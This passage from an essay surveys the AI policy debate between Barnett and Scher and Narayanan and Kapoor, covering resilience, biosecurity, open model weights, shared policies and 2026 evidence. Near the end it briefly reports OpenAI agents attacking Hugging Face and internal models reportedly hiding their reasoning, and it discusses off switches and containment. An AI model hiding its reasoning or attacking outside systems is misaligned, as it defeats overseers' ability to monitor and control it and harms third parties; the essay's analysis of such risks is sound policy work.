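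Barnett and Scher doubt that controls like these would hold against a system much more intelligent than its supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea, and that their essay describes a world where AI is far more advanced than today's but still under human control. They decline to predict what comes after that, arguing that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers.

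Their main policy is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises the four kinds of measure they propose: protecting democratic institutions, building the skills and policies needed for good defences, taking steps that would help however AI develops, and taking steps that help if AI stays under human control.

Biological weapons show how the forecast leads to this policy. If AI's effects depend on slow steps in the physical world, so do many of its harms. An AI might explain how to make a pathogen, but an attacker still has to get materials, use specialised equipment and learn skills that are hard to pick up from text. The research question is where in this sequence defenders could most reliably stop the attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's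 help and seeing which checks fail. The resulting policies include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

This reasoning doesn't work equally well for every kind of harm. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is normal at all. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. By their account, Thompson accepted that AI's effects on jobs had been slow, but thought its dangers justified extraordinary action by governments. They explained that slow adoption was never their argument about misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from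 a new ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic about defenders. For years, security researchers have had free tools that find software flaws at a scale no person could match, and which have become a core part of cyber defence. But the defenders who now need help include schools, hospitals and small government agencies, and according to Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory, organisations like these adopt new tools slowly. The two partly concede the point, saying that resilience requires competent everyday policymaking and that the American government isn't very good at it.

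### Should developers release model weights?

A model's weights are the parameters it learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without supervision and can often retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back.

Barnett and Scher worry that terrorists could use an open model to make weapons. They also worry that an open model that is harmless in itself might speed up AI research, allowing so many more groups to work at the frontier that governments could no longer stop them all. They suggest withholding a model if releasing it would make an off switch impossible.

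Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions would fail and do damage. They estimated in May 2026 that freely available models were at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for longer than that, a government would have to license releases and perhaps limit who could use a model over the internet. They consider this extraordinary because it would act before any harm had occurred and burden companies that had not attacked anyone. If officials also relied on emergency powers, they would bypass normal democratic scrutiny.

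| | Barnett and Scher | Kapoor and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|
| What to find out | Could governments still halt AI development after the release? | Do attackers or defenders gain more from it? |
| How to study it | Measure how much the model speeds up AI research | Have experts try to misuse it, and see what stops them |
| Advice | Block the most dangerous releases and offer supervised access instead | Keep release legal and pay for better defences |
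| Main weakness | A developer abroad may release a similar model | The defences may not be ready in time |

Kapoor and Narayanan compare such restrictions with the American government's attempts to control encryption software. The government limited exports, asked for secret ways to read people's messages and investigated a programmer who had released his code. Courts and officials later reversed most of this, and encryption now protects online banking. The case is a good warning about overreaction, but encryption mainly protects people, so we can learn little from it about a technology that might help attackers more than defenders.

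Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that controls on nuclear weapons worked because bombs need enriched uranium, whereas AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. Barnett and Scher would answer that advanced chips are such a bottleneck, since they come from a few suppliers and are easy to count. Both sides are partly right, because training a frontier model takes a great many chips but running a copy takes far fewer. A government can therefore use chips to control who trains such a model, but has much less control once somebody has released it. This means the decision to release a model matters more than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. It also means a ban that covers only some countries would be less useful than Barnett and Scher would need it to be.

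Toner takes a third position in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner agrees that restrictions can't work for long, but objects that their opponents often don't address the danger that remains. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner proposes that governments and companies use this interval as an "adaptation buffer" to prepare for the ability to become common. The advice resembles Kapoor and Narayanan's but adds a deadline, which gives officials a reason to start with the defences that take longest to build.

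### Policies that both sides accept

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three authors of *AI 2027*. It began at a workshop where some of them spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, failed to find any. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agree on several policies:

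- Developers should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test models during training as well as at the end.
- Governments should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers, and hire people who understand AI.
- Researchers should keep working on how to align AI with human values, but nobody should rely on this as the only defence.
- AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
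- Governments should watch for an intelligence explosion that a company keeps secret.

They support these policies for different reasons, as in the incompletely theorized agreements that Stix and Maas described. *AI 2027* supports disclosure because it forecasts that AI will start automating AI research within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would lead to superintelligence, but they want better evidence about where AI is heading.

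Barnett and Scher's agenda overlaps with the statement, though they were not part of it. They ask what governments should be able to see inside AI companies, and how auditors could confirm that a company has released the same model it tested. They also share some practical ideas with Narayanan and Kapoor, including checks on DNA synthesis and circuit breakers that keep a failure from spreading through a power grid. Much of this work would be useful even if one of the two forecasts were completely wrong.

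The off switch is harder to agree on. Kapoor and Narayanan would probably object that it is precautionary and restricts companies that have hurt nobody. A treaty approved by national legislatures would at least avoid their third objection, about bypassing democratic government. They might accept an emergency plan to shut down one rogue system more readily than a worldwide moratorium lasting decades. Barnett and Scher consider emergency measures insufficient, though they say many people already support them.

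*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) proposes resilience as the central goal of AI policy because experts disagree so much about the future. This is sensible for shocks that society can recover from, but it doesn't address Barnett and Scher's greatest fear, a shock that nobody survives.

Agreement on a policy also doesn't mean that anyone will follow it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to the core functions of critical infrastructure in the United States faster than safeguards can keep up. An AI that advises a power company's engineers doesn't control the grid autonomously, but the engineers could come to depend on it so heavily that the difference stops mattering.

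### What Narayanan and Kapoor now grant

On 10 November 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe advanced AI as a transformative general-purpose technology, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and think society will need "dramatic institutional change" to adapt.

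Some of this is a smaller concession than it sounds. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity in 2025, and later that year they stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. Their research plans have changed more. In the joint statement, they quoted an earlier explanation that they rarely discussed AI improving itself because they did not think it would lead to superintelligence. They now plan to test regularly whether AI can do AI research, which they describe as taking the possibility seriously.

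Kapoor and colleagues still dispute that better AI will remove the obstacles to social change. They sort views of AI by whether people take its potential and these obstacles seriously. They place many AI company heads among those who see the potential but not the obstacles, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, because these critics treat slower progress in AI as the main way to keep people safe. Barnett and Scher fit this description. A third group sees the obstacles clearly but wants to protect existing professions and institutions from change, whereas Kapoor and colleagues want to reform them. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for instance, they would ask whether regulators could make safe trials faster.

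The description is a little unfair to Barnett and Scher. Someone can believe that clinical trials will delay cures for years and still fear a terrorist or an AI with its own goals, because neither would ask a regulator for permission. Kapoor and Narayanan had made the same point about attackers in May. Their best reply is that attackers face obstacles too, since they need laboratories, money and materials, which governments can make harder to get.

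### The evidence from 2026

In the joint statement, both sides expected that in early 2029 AI would still "not be able to independently discover new science". This already looked doubtful by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reported that in May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. In December, GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* reported that another OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shapes of spaces.

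The forecast may still be technically correct, since mathematics isn't an experimental science and a mathematician guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. But the results clearly strengthen Barnett and Scher's premise that AI will surpass experts in many fields.

They are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose main claim is about adoption. In 2025 the two warned that readers who had moved slightly towards their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might not have understood that view. By the same logic, an impressive model shouldn't move readers away from it. This position is consistent, but it makes their main claim slow to test.

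Some of their other predictions are easier to check. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the job market may still be recognisable in 2035, but argues that events have disproved, or will soon disprove, the essay's predictions about AI's abilities in forecasting and persuasion. Those predictions are about what AI can do, so slow adoption can't be used to defend them. According to a comment on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked straight away in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change the assessment.

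In a related test, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

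This fits what Kapoor and colleagues call a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof line by line, so a model gets a clear signal in training and mathematicians know when it has succeeded. Nobody can check a research report that way. In the first tests by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers that AI agents had written about AI.

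Barnett and Scher could reply that 82 percent isn't far from a passing grade, and that models have been improving quickly. The results also come from one organisation's work, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. So the tests are evidence of a gap in late 2026, but they don't show that it will last.

The economic figures also look fairly normal. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour was 2.1 percent higher than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent so far, and called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The effects are larger in particular jobs. Revelio Labs, which analyses workforce data, found that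 call-centre employment worldwide had fallen 5.3 percent from its 2023 peak.

These figures are what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but they are weak evidence against the opposing forecast. In the joint statement, the *AI 2027* team also expected AI to spread through the economy gradually until it could do almost everything people can. At the time, their median dates for that ranged from 2030 to 2035. A weak effect on productivity in 2026 is compatible with both forecasts. The report on critical infrastructure also suggests that organisations may adopt AI quickly and still take years to use it well or safely, so claims that adoption is slow now need to distinguish initial uptake from effective or safe use.

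Evidence about control is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to reconcile with their view. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and some internal models reportedly hide their reasoning. Both sides agreed in 2025 that companies could not yet align AI reliably, so deciding between them depends on whether other safeguards work, not on bad behaviour alone. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the agents had more access than they needed, which the principle of least privilege is meant to prevent. Barnett and Scher could answer that if companies can't contain systems that still fail at ordinary research tasks, they are unlikely to contain much better ones.

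The prospects for a halt are mixed too. The heads of several leading laboratories backed a slowdown in September 2026, but President Trump rejected one. Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models needed little computing suggests that inspections would be harder than many people had assumed.

The most informative test is probably whether AI can automate AI research. Barnett and Scher see such automation as one likely path to superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor have said that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if it happens. Kapoor and colleagues hope that frequent tests will give early warning, but a warning is useful only if governments can act on it. In mid-2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were still waiting for concrete federal action even on policies both sides support, such as transparency and audits. Barnett and Scher want governments to have an off switch ready before the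 warning comes, though they admit that nobody has yet worked out which test result should lead governments to use it, or how many false alarms they could tolerate.
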